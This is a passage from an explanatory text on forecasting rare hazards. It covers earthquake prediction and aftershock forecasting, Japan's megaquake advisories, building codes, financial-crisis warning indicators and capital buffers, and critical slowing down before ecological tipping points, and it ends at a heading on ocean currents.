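After Haicheng and Tangshan, it was still unclear whether better instruments would have found a reliable precursor. Parkfield, California, on the San Andreas fault, seemed an ideal place to test this. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In the mid-1980s seismologists estimated a 90% to 95% chance that the next would come by 1993. They installed a dense network of seismometers, strainmeters (which measure tiny changes in the shape of the rock) and creepmeters (which measure slow movement across the fault).

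In October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake at Parkfield, officials announced a 37% chance that the larger earthquake expected there would strike within 72 hours. It didn't strike until September 28, 2004, eleven years late, though its size and location were roughly as expected. The instruments recorded no usable precursor, not even a foreshock like the magnitude 5 earthquakes that came 17 minutes before the main ones in 1934 and 1966.

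The forecast was much too confident for a record of six earthquakes, which gives only five gaps, ranging from 12 to 32 years. The forecasters treated the early arrival of the 1934 earthquake as an exception, which made the others look more regular. The next gap, ending in 2004, was 38 years, longer than any of the previous five.

Parkfield is strong evidence against a large, easily measured precursor to magnitude 6 earthquakes. It is weaker evidence against one for magnitude 8 or 9 earthquakes, since a much larger slow slip might precede a much larger rupture.

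### A faint signal in GPS data

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Bletery and Nocquet looked for a signal too weak to see before any single earthquake. They collected 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above. For each station they calculated how the ground should move if the fault were already slipping slowly at the place where the earthquake would start. They then combined the records into one total:

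S(t) = sum over all records of u(t) · g ÷ σ²

Here u(t) is the station's measured movement at time t, g is the expected movement, and σ is the noise level at that station. The dot product u · g is positive when the ground moves in the expected direction and negative when it moves the opposite way, so random noise should mostly cancel while a real signal should add up.

The total fluctuated around zero until about two hours before the earthquakes, then rose. Bletery and Nocquet found a comparable rise in only 0.03% of 100,000 sets of records from random times.

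Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, two earthquake researchers, objected online that the rise could come from common-mode noise, meaning errors that shift the measured positions of many GPS stations in a region together. Mistakes in the satellites' estimated orbits can cause such errors, for example. They don't cancel out as well as random noise, especially if a few earthquakes with many stations dominate the total. To remove them, an analyst can average the movement of stations more than 200 km from the earthquake, where slow slip should barely register, and subtract that average from every station's movement.

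In their 2024 paper, Bletery and Nocquet tried this on the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, and the signal vanished. But the same subtraction also erased an artificial slow-slip signal that they had added to data from the day before each earthquake, so the disappearance doesn't prove that the original signal was noise. When they added the artificial signal to noise from other periods, however, the subtraction usually made it clearer, which supports the critics.

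Their other tests give mixed support. The signal was strongest when they assumed the correct location for each earthquake, and it appeared only when the assumed direction of slip was roughly correct. But when they shuffled the expected movements among the stations, 6.5% of the shuffled versions had a signal at least as strong as the real one, which is much weaker evidence than 0.03%. The signal also weakens a lot without the three earthquakes that contribute most to the total. Bletery and Nocquet accept that noise may account for a significant part of the signal, and they withdrew an earlier suggestion that an oscillation before Japan's magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake in 2011 was a precursor.

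The signal may still be real, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Good tests would be to have a separate team process the GPS data differently and to look for the signal in new earthquakes.

Even a real signal would be hard to use. Suppose instruments improved enough to detect it on a single fault that has one large earthquake a century, but gave a false alarm in 0.03% of two-hour periods. A century contains about 438,000 such periods, so there would be about 130 false alarms for every large earthquake.

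### What machine learning has found

Recent searches use machine learning to look for patterns among huge numbers of small earthquakes. TechNews' *預測地震有曙光？* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Communications* whose algorithm grouped small earthquakes into "families". It found unusual changes in how the small earthquakes clustered and released stress weeks to months before some large earthquakes, but not before others. Israelinfo's *ИИ разглядел скрытые предвестники крупных землетрясений* attributes the work to GFZ, a German earth science centre, and adds that the USGS doesn't expect to be able to predict earthquakes in the foreseeable future. A usable warning would also require knowing what share of alarms are false, preferably from forecasts made in advance.

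The older search for chemical and physical signs continues too. *A global dataset of fluid-based pre-seismic anomalies in crustal environments* (2026) gathers published reports of changes before earthquakes, mostly in groundwater and in radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from rock. The dataset may help researchers decide what to monitor, but it includes only cases in which a change was followed by an earthquake.

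Small earthquakes may be more useful as a warning where people cause the large ones. Fracking companies inject fluid into rock to release oil or gas, and this can set off earthquakes. *Tiny tremors can't always warn when fracking will trigger a bigger quake* (Gramling, 2026) describes a study of 70,000 earthquakes in which tiny tremors often, but not always, came before larger ones. A company that detects these tremors can stop injecting. The warning can be useful even if it is often wrong, because pausing a well costs much less than evacuating a city.

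### Forecasting aftershocks

Seismologists can forecast aftershocks reasonably well, because a large earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. The rate of aftershocks is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the main shock, so a fault with 100 on the first day would have about 10 on the tenth day and one on the hundredth. Real counts are less regular. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off northeastern Japan on April 20, 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年４月20日16時53分頃の三陸沖の地震について* (2026) lists 15 earthquakes with perceptible shaking that day, including the main shock, and 2, 6, 5, 2, 1 and 2 on the following six days.

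The standard model, ETAS ("epidemic-type aftershock sequence"), works much like the branching process for Ebola in the previous section, except that larger earthquakes trigger more new ones. It draws each earthquake's magnitude from the Gutenberg-Richter law. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) tests such a model by running 10,000 simulations of the next 24 hours and checking whether the real earthquakes look like a typical run.

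In a much larger test that finished recently, 27 models automatically issued more than 50,000 next-day forecasts for California over eleven years. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* compares these forecasts with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above that followed. About 95% of the models were consistent with the magnitudes, two-thirds with the locations, but only a quarter with the number of earthquakes. Environmental News Network's *New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions* calls the results the strongest evidence yet that models can reliably describe the next day's earthquake activity.

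These forecasts were made in advance, but "consistent" means only that the observed earthquakes fell within a model's plausible range. The test also provides very little evidence about large earthquakes, because with b = 1, only about one in 1,100 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above reaches magnitude 7.

So far, machine learning has helped more with these forecasts than with prediction. Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues reported in 2023 that their neural network, RECAST, beat ETAS when they trained it on more than 10,000 earthquakes. BGS's *New research shows artificial intelligence earthquake tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds* (2025) describes models that forecast the number and location of aftershocks almost immediately, where current methods can take hours or days. The speed is valuable because aftershocks are most frequent soon after the main earthquake.

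### Japan's advisories

Japan uses the same clustering to warn of possible megaquakes, which are earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above. When a large earthquake strikes near a fault that could produce one, the government may advise people to be ready for a megaquake over the following week.

| Date of advisory | Magnitude of the first earthquake | Stated chance of a much larger one within about a week | Megaquake that week? |
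|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 7.1 | 1 in several hundred | No |
| December 2025 | 7.5 | 1 in 100 | No |
| April 2026 | 7.7 | 1 in 100 | No |

The 2024 advisory was the first of its kind and concerned the Nankai Trough, a long undersea fault off southern Japan. The official estimate then was a 70% to 80% chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 earthquake there within 30 years, or about 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary week if the risk were constant. The seismologist Naoshi Hirata estimated that the chance after the earthquake was one in several hundred, a few times higher (Science News, *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*). A second earthquake of about the same size as the first was much more likely, since 10% to 20% of past cases had one (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, 2024).

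Some seismologists thought that even the small estimated chance of a megaquake was an overestimate. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024), in *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?*, pointed out that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 strike that area roughly every 30 years, probably without producing megaquakes. They also thought the 2024 shock was probably too far from the part of the fault that breaks in megaquakes to bring that part much closer to failure. ABC7's *Japan issues advisory for a possible megaquake following 7.5-magnitude temblor* (2025) reports that the warning's vague wording led to panic buying, cancelled events and closed businesses.

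The two later advisories covered the northern Pacific coast, where the weekly chance rises from about 0.1% to 1%. In April 2026 the authorities asked residents of 182 municipalities to be ready to evacuate at once, and lifted the advisory a week later, according to Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). This request makes sense under the cost-loss rule because keeping a bag packed takes very little effort. Evacuating the whole coast on a 1% chance would be much harder to justify.

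Three weeks without a megaquake don't show that the advisories were wrong. If the stated chances were right, all three weeks would be quiet about 98% of the time. Even if the true chances were ten times as high, all three would be quiet about 79% of the time. Japan would need to issue hundreds of advisories to check the figures properly, so the figures come from records of past earthquakes worldwide.

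The advisories will also miss some megaquakes. The northern system requires a first earthquake of at least magnitude 7.0 on the scale that measures movement on the fault, so a megaquake with no large foreshock would come without notice. On June 25, 2026, an earthquake off Iwate shook the land harder than April's had. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年６月25日07時30分頃の岩手県沖の地震に伴う北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に係る調査結果について* (2026) explains that there was no advisory because the earthquake measured only 6.8 on that scale. But today's rules would have put an advisory in force before the Tohoku earthquake, which with its tsunami killed more than 18,000 people, because a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck 51 hours earlier.

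### Alarms once the ground is moving

Japan, like California, has earthquake early warning. In December 2025 its alarm went out 4.1 seconds after instruments detected the first waves, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. An alert that fast can leave enough time to get under a table or start slowing a train, though the places nearest the rupture may get no notice.

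Alarms this fast have to estimate an earthquake's size while it may still be growing. The first public alarm for the 2011 Tohoku earthquake was based on an estimate of about magnitude 7, so it didn't cover Tokyo, which then shook strongly. Estimates can also be too high, as in the magnitude 9.9 alert of October 2026, which Japan's weather agency cancelled after eight minutes (Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026)).

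### Protection that needs no warning

A strong building protects the people inside whenever an earthquake comes, so its designers need to know only how hard the ground is likely to shake during its lifetime. The Los Angeles area has a 60% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake over 30 years, which implies about a 78% chance during the 50 years a house might stand. The chance of severe shaking at that house over those 50 years is lower, but still far higher than in any given week.

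Hazard maps give these long-run odds for each location. They combine the rate of earthquakes on each fault with estimates of how strongly the ground will shake at different distances. Many building codes use the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years on average. Engineers then design buildings not to collapse at that level, even if the damage is too expensive to repair.

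Even quite uncertain odds can be useful. In 2025 a Japanese government committee replaced its single estimate of the 30-year probability of a Nankai Trough megaquake with two ranges: 60% to more than 90% by one method, and 20% to 50% by another. Either is high enough to justify strong buildings. Better estimates would mainly help decide where to spend money first. Martin-Jones describes a new model that uses a fault's whole history of earthquakes, which should help on faults that break at irregular intervals.

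The 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes in southern Japan provided good evidence that building codes work. Engineers later surveyed wooden houses in the worst-hit part of the town of Mashiki. About 28% of those built before Japan tightened its code in 1981 had collapsed, compared with about 9% of those built from 1981 to 2000 and about 2% of those built after Japan tightened the code again in 2000. Rot and wear in the older houses may explain some of the difference, but all of the houses went through much the same shaking.

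Comparisons between countries also suggest that building codes save lives, though other differences confound them. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti, which had almost no enforced building standards, killed at least 100,000 people by most estimates. The next month a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Chile, which has had strict standards for decades, released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 525. Haiti's earthquake was much closer to a large city, and Haiti is far poorer, so codes explain only part of the difference in deaths. In August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake exposed more than 800,000 people in Japan to very strong shaking. In *M7.1 earthquake strikes southern Japan; megaquake advisory issued*, Bradley and Hubbard (2024) expected few or no deaths because of the country's strong building codes, and nobody died.

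A building code helps only if builders follow it. Turkey had a modern code when two large earthquakes struck in February 2023, but many buildings didn't meet it, and more than 50,000 people died there. New rules also don't protect existing buildings unless somebody pays to strengthen them, and owners are often reluctant to pay for protection against an earthquake that may not come for decades.

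## Financial crises: visible weakness, unpredictable timing

A financial crisis, like an earthquake, follows a slow build-up of stress. Economists can measure much of that stress, and a crisis is more likely when it is high. They are much worse at predicting when a crisis will start, partly because the timing depends on what people expect one another to do.

### How a bank run starts

Credit and asset prices tend to push each other up. When house prices rise, banks will lend more against the same house, and buyers with larger loans bid prices up again. Few borrowers default, because anyone in trouble can sell the house for more than the loan, so lenders relax their standards. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) cites an estimate that US mortgage lenders gradually went from lending 70% to 80% of a home's value to 90% to 100%. If the loan is 75%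 of the value, prices have to fall by a quarter before the home is worth less than the debt, but if the loan is 95%, a 5% fall is enough.

Another weakness of banks is that depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the loans it funds take years to repay. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 how this can destroy a bank whose loans are sound. Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. It has $20,000 in cash and $90,000 in loans, so it owns $10,000 more than it owes. All the borrowers will repay eventually, but if the bank has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets only 60% of their value.

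| Depositors who withdraw | Loans the bank must sell | Loans left | Owed to those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| 35 | $25,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 74 | $90,000 | none | $26,000 |

The bank can pay everyone in full as long as no more than 35 people withdraw. A depositor who expects 10 others to withdraw should leave the money in, and one who expects 60 others to withdraw should try to withdraw before them. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. An inspector who knew everything about the loans could see that a run was possible, but not whether it would happen this week or in ten years.

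The inspector could still work out how vulnerable the bank is. If the loans would sell for 90% of their value, the bank could raise $101,000 and pay everybody at once, so nobody would have a reason to run. If the borrowers were going to repay only $75,000, the bank would fail even if its depositors were patient. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, describe a similar middle range for currencies, which they call a "zone of vulnerability". Investors who attack a currency in this zone might succeed, but an attack is not inevitable.

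Silicon Valley Bank in California spent months in this position. At the end of 2022 its accounts showed about $15 billion of losses on bonds it had not sold, nearly as much as its shareholders' stake, but most depositors stayed. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

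### The signals method

Economists began building formal warning systems in the 1990s. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises* describes the best known. It counts a crisis when an index that combines falls in the currency and in the central bank's foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its average. It tracks 15 monthly indicators, such as exports and credit growth. Each gives a signal when it passes a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

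The threshold is a percentile of each country's own readings, which allows for the fact that some economies are always more volatile than others. For each indicator, the researchers choose the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of quiet months with a signal ÷ share of pre-crisis months with a signal

Suppose an indicator has 500 monthly readings, and 100 of them fall in the two years before a crisis.

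| Readings that count as a signal | Pre-crisis months with a signal | Quiet months with a signal | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 30% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 400 | 0.38 |
| Highest 20% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 400 | 0.25 |
| Highest 10% | 20 of 100 | 30 of 400 | 0.38 |

The method would pick the highest 20%. Its ratio is the inverse of the multiplier in Bayes' theorem, so a ratio of 0.25 means that a signal multiplies the odds of a crisis by 4. In this example, it raises the probability from 20% to 50%. Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one index that gives more weight to those with lower ratios.

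Berg and Pattillo repeated the exercise on data for 23 countries up to April 1995. The real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are compared with foreign ones, had a ratio of 0.25. But only 8 of the 15 indicators had a ratio below 1, and the other seven were useless for warning of a crisis.

### What the models missed in 1997 and 2008

Berg and Pattillo then tested how well the system would have warned of the Asian crisis, which began in Thailand in July 1997. They set the thresholds using only data available before the crisis began, and counted an alarm whenever the index implied a chance above 25% of a crisis within two years. Each entry in the table is one country in one month.

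| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

The system flagged 25% of the pre-crisis months. A crisis followed 37% of its alarms, compared with 27% of all months. The alarms were therefore better than guessing, but each one multiplied the odds of a crisis by only about 1.7.

The system had some success at ranking countries by how badly they would suffer, and explained 28% of the variation. But it put the risk in Thailand and Indonesia below 17% throughout 1996, about the same as in Argentina and Mexico, which avoided a crisis. It put the risk in the Philippines and Brazil above 30%, though neither had a crisis by the system's definition that year.

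Two rival models did no better than guesswork. With so few crises to learn from, researchers can easily find a formula that fits the last one. One of the two models, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, explained 69% of the variation in how badly countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994, but the best version that Berg and Pattillo tried explained 5% in 1997. Tornell then made some apparently small changes, and the model fitted 1997 well, but other researchers found that the new version did poorly in 1998.

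Professional observers didn't see the crisis coming either. The rating agency Moody's gave Thailand a negative outlook in February 1997 but did not downgrade the other Asian crisis countries until the middle of the year or later.

In a study of 102 crises in 20 countries, Kaminsky (2000) found that they generally struck economies already in distress, and disputed the idea that the Asian crises were a new type that nobody could have forecast. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that an extended signals system anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises but had several weaknesses. These findings are consistent with Berg and Pattillo's results, since an indicator can be informative and still miss most crises.

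The 2008 crisis gave economists an easier test, because they already knew when it had happened and only had to explain why some countries suffered more than others. Rose and Spiegel measured severity in 107 countries from the 2008 changes in economic output, the stock market, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. They tried more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier. Only the rise in share prices before the crisis was reliably linked to severity, while house price growth and the quality of regulation were among the factors that were not. In their 2011 update, Rose and Spiegel again found few reliable indicators, though countries with current account surpluses (roughly, those that earned more abroad than they spent there) seemed better protected.

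These results cast doubt on efforts to forecast crises country by country. They are weaker evidence that debt build-up doesn't matter, because Rose and Spiegel left out the links between countries. If American mortgage losses spread through banks that owned American securities, a country could suffer badly without having had a boom of its own. Their measure of severity also ranked Japan as relatively unaffected, partly because the yen rose, even though Japanese output fell sharply at the end of 2008.

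### Credit booms and the odds of a crisis

Indicators of banking crises have a better record, especially when a warning counts as correct if a crisis follows within several years. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, regularly publishes the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's private debt, as a percentage of GDP, and its long-run trend. If debt is 160% of GDP and the trend is 148%, the gap is 12 points. The BIS calculates the trend for each date from earlier data only, as a regulator at the time would have had to.

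In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann choose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two-thirds of crises. Without the two-thirds requirement, the lowest ratio could belong to a threshold so strict that it rarely gave a signal. Their threshold for the credit gap is 9 points. The United Kingdom's gap passed it within the three years before both the 1991 and 2007 crises, but also at times when no crisis followed. A higher threshold would remove some of those false alarms, but one above 11.5 points would miss the 2007 crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues write that such indicators "cannot be expected to pinpoint the specific timing of a crisis".

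Credit growth is more informative when asset prices are rising too. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country was in the "red zone" if its credit growth over three years was in the top fifth of the whole sample and its asset price growth was in the top third. Businesses and households had separate red zones, based on share prices for businesses and house prices for households. A banking crisis began within three years in 45% of business red-zone years and 37% of household ones, compared with about 7% in normal times.

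Greenwood and colleagues also tried a looser "yellow zone" and a stricter rule that required both sectors to be in the red zone at once.

| Warning | Crises with a warning in the previous three years | Warning years followed by a crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Both sectors in the red zone | 7 of 44 (16%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Either sector in the red zone | 32 of 50 (64%) | 61 of 170 (36%) |
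| Either sector in the yellow zone | 41 of 50 (82%) | 103 of 515 (20%) |

These are strong results for an event with a base rate of 4% a year, but they leave the timing very uncertain. In the first year after a red-zone reading, the chance of a crisis was only 13% or 14%. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. Someone who predicted a crisis for the following year at each of those readings would have been wrong the first four times.

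The red zone also missed 18 of the 50 crises. Nine of them followed booms that fell just short of its thresholds, so the yellow zone caught them. The yellow zone missed the other nine, seven of which came soon after an earlier crisis, before credit and prices had time to boom again. A different indicator might catch these repeat crises.

Crises can also spread from abroad. Germany was nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Taking that share into account, Greenwood and colleagues estimated a 37% chance of a German crisis within three years, and one began in 2008. This may help explain why Rose and Spiegel, who looked only at conditions inside each country, found so little.

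Greenwood and colleagues designed their rule after 2008, so they could have chosen one that happened to fit the past. In one of several checks for this, they set the thresholds each year using only earlier data. Being in the red zone then raised the three-year chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points for businesses, down from 38, and by 24 points for households, down from 30. The idea that credit booms cause crises is also much older than the data. The pattern is therefore probably real, but the rule still needs to be tested on crises that happened after its design, because the Asian crisis showed how much a model's performance can drop on such crises.

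A 40% chance of a crisis is easily high enough to justify some precautions. Greenwood and colleagues cite studies that put the average cost of a crisis at about 145% of a year's GDP, counting output lost in later years. At a 40% chance, a measure that prevented a tenth of that damage would be worth about 6% of GDP on average. Greenwood and colleagues also found that growth was fairly normal when no crisis followed a red-zone reading, and suggest that false alarms may therefore cost little. But that finding doesn't measure what a country would lose if its government cut off a harmless boom.

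### Indicators that change behaviour

Banks, investors and governments react to financial indicators, much as people react to epidemic forecasts. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people.

Banks did this with capital, the part of their funding that comes from their owners and absorbs losses first. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, generally required a bank to have $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages. Rose and Spiegel cite an argument that Basel I's lower capital requirements for securitised loans, which banks package together and sell to investors, encouraged banks to move loans into separate companies that did not appear on their balance sheets. Many banks had promised to support these companies, so they bore some of the losses in 2007 and 2008. Until then, the banks' capital ratios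 had made them look safer than they were, without the banks needing to break any rules or deliberately conceal anything.

A public warning can also start a crisis. If an official announced that the bank in the earlier example could survive 35 withdrawals but not 36, every depositor would have a reason to withdraw their money immediately. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* raises the same concern about currency forecasts, which may become self-fulfilling if investors act on them. On September 13, 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next morning, customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings.

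Other warnings may prevent a crisis because, as Berg and Pattillo point out, governments or lenders may act on them in time. The warning then counts as a false alarm, and the indicator looks less accurate than it is. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, 109 of the 170 red-zone years had no crisis in the next three years. Some of those booms were probably harmless and regulators may have stopped others, but the totals don't show how many were of each kind. Governments are also most likely to watch whatever went wrong last time, so the next crisis may well begin somewhere else.

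### Capital buffers

Because regulators can see weakness but can't predict when a crisis will come, they require banks to hold more capital than they need in ordinary times. Suppose the owners of the bank in the example had put in another $10,000 and the bank had lent it out. The bank could then lose $20,000 on its loans, instead of $10,000, without owing more than it owned. It could also survive 50 withdrawals instead of 35. The extra capital helps whenever a run comes, just as a strong building helps whenever an earthquake comes.

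After 2008, regulators tried to link some of this protection to a warning. Basel III, an agreement of 2010, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, which national authorities raise during a boom and cut when trouble starts. The standard guide uses the credit gap. The buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and reaches 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, at 10 points. Between those limits:

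buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%. Banks normally get up to a year to raise the capital, which works only because the indicator tends to rise well before a crisis.

Good early evidence supported using the gap. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crisis*, found that the gap and the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments, consistently predicted crises better than other indicators. But the gap depends heavily on how economists estimate the trend. After a long boom the trend is high, so the gap may barely rise during a new boom.

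Recent assessments are mixed. Oyungerel and Erdenebileg (2025), in *Technical Development of Countercyclical Capital Buffer Implementation in Mongolia’s Banking Sector*, found credit gaps among the strongest predictors of banking crises in Mongolian data from 2000 to 2024, though 25 years in one country is a short record for such rare events. *Measuring Credit Gaps* (2026), by the Eurasian development fund EFSD, proposes a different way to estimate the trend in emerging economies. Slovakia's standard gap was minus 12 points in March 2026, which implies a capital buffer of zero, but its central bank, NBS (2026), says the figure is not currently meaningful because the data series is too short.

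Regulators also differ in how much they rely on the gap. The Reserve Bank of India's *Review of Requirement of Counter-Cyclical Capital Buffer* (2026) keeps it as the main indicator and concludes that India doesn't need to activate its buffer yet. Slovenia's central bank, Banka Slovenije (2026), uses it as one of several risk indicators. A 2025 report from the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board suggested giving the gap less prominence in EU law, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*.

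Finadium's *Basel Committee reviews use of positive neutral countercyclical capital buffers* reports that a growing number of countries have adopted the "positive neutral" approach, which requires banks to hold some buffer even when the indicators show no unusual risk. This protects against crises that credit indicators miss, including those that start outside the financial system. On March 11, 2020, for example, the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending during the COVID-19 pandemic. No credit indicator had signalled the pandemic, but the Bank only had to recognise that the emergency had begun.

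Banks may lend less while they hold the extra capital. In Mongolia, Oyungerel and Erdenebileg estimate that raising banks' capital ratio by one percentage point lowers the share of their assets that they lend out by 0.74 points. Releasing the capital in a crisis could raise lending by much more. The European University Institute (EUI) cites a theoretical model in which cutting the requirement by one point in bad times raises lending by up to 10%.

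## Lakes and ocean currents: a general statistical sign of coming collapse

Most precursors are specific to one hazard, as rising sulfur dioxide is to volcanoes. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) made the one serious proposal for a precursor that many systems share. It suggested that ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may show similar statistical signs as they approach a tipping point. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small shocks as it nears some tipping points. Researchers can look for this without knowing in detail how the system works, which is attractive for a hazard with no record of past cases.

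### Why recovery slows

Let x be the difference between the amount of algae in a lake and its normal level. At each time step a fraction a of the difference remains, and the weather adds a new random shock:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

If a is 0.5, a shock of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If a is 0.9, it shrinks only to 9, 8.1 and 7.3. If a is 1, the shock doesn't shrink, so the lake never recovers.

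Slow recovery also makes the swings larger, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Let V be the variance of x (its average squared distance from normal) and s² the variance of the noise. In the long run V stays the same from one step to the next, so V = a²V + s². Rearranging gives:

V = s² ÷ (1 − a²)

| a | Steps for a shock to halve | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
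|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance about fourfold, even though the shocks stay the same size. Successive readings also become more alike, because their correlation, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals a in this model. Researchers therefore usually look for variance and autocorrelation to rise together.

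In the standard model of a tipping point, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. If shocks arrive continuously, the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so the rise in variance is clearest close to the threshold. The variance has risen by only 41% halfway to the threshold, doubled when a quarter of the distance is left, and quadrupled when a sixteenth is left.

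### When the sign fails

This derivation assumes small shocks, slowly worsening conditions and a real threshold. A single large shock, such as a chemical spill, can push a healthy system into collapse without any slowing beforehand.

Fast change can also make these signs unreliable. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) explains that they appear in systems that closely follow a slowly changing steady state. If conditions change too fast, a system can fall behind and tip before it reaches the threshold at which its old state would have become unstable.

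Some systems may have no such threshold. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which threshold-type responses were rarely detectable. A forest that declines steadily as the climate dries may be in serious trouble without ever nearing a tipping point. Lohmann notes that the statistical signs can also come before non-catastrophic changes. Nor do the signs show what state the system will move to. In simulations, for example, the Greenland ice sheet has four alternative stable states, including ones in which only its northern or southern part has collapsed.

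Even where the theory applies, researchers need a lot of data. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) simulated honeybee colonies that collapse as foraging bees die faster. The warning signs were statistically significant in records of 10,000 days, or about 27 years. But detecting them reliably required longer records and more frequent measurements than beekeepers normally have, and a real colony infested with mites can collapse within a year or two.

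### An experiment on a whole lake

The strongest field evidence for the theory comes from an experiment that deliberately caused a shift in a lake's food web. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) began with a lake full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The lake had only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. The researchers added 12 more in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 that July. For comparison, they left alone a neighbouring lake where bass already dominated.

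The bass produced about 1,300 young in 2009. The small fish hid in the shallows or gathered in shoals, and their numbers fell. Larger zooplankton became more common, and the amount of algae began to fluctuate. By about August 18, 2010, the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, zooplankton and algae.

Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. The researchers calculated the indicators from daily values over the previous 28 days. In July 2009 the recovery rate in the altered lake fell close to zero, and autocorrelation came close to 1. Variance was high for most of that year and into early 2010. The neighbouring lake had the same weather but showed no comparable changes, so weather probably didn't cause the changes in the altered lake.

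The signs therefore appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. But the shift was already under way when they appeared, and the experiment didn't test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped it. A lake manager needs to know how much time is left before the change becomes irreversible, which could be much less than a year.

Carpenter and colleagues also designed the experiment to give the theory its best chance, by changing the lake slowly, measuring it constantly and comparing it with a second lake. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* adds that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. The experiment shows that the signs can precede a shift, but one altered lake and one comparison lake are too few to calculate a false alarm ratio.

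### Counting the systems that survive

Much of the other evidence comes from records of systems known to have collapsed. But in Boettiger and Hastings's simulations, populations that died out purely by chance often showed the same signs beforehand.

Although the populations did die out, Boettiger and Hastings explain that these were not successful warnings. When the signs appeared, each population was still being pulled back strongly towards its normal size, so it was more likely to recover than to collapse. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large swing can produce the same misleading pattern, whether or not a collapse follows.

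Real slowing can also be hard to detect. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) concludes that variance and autocorrelation can be unreliable even when the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes. It recommends estimating the trade-off between false alarms and missed events for a given dataset before relying on any warning.

The bee study by Proverbio and colleagues is valuable because it compares temperature records from hives that later collapsed with records from hives that survived. They found trends that looked like critical slowing down, but these did little to distinguish the two groups. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a weak one. Hive temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, so a better measure might give a better warning.

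### A date for the collapse of an ocean current

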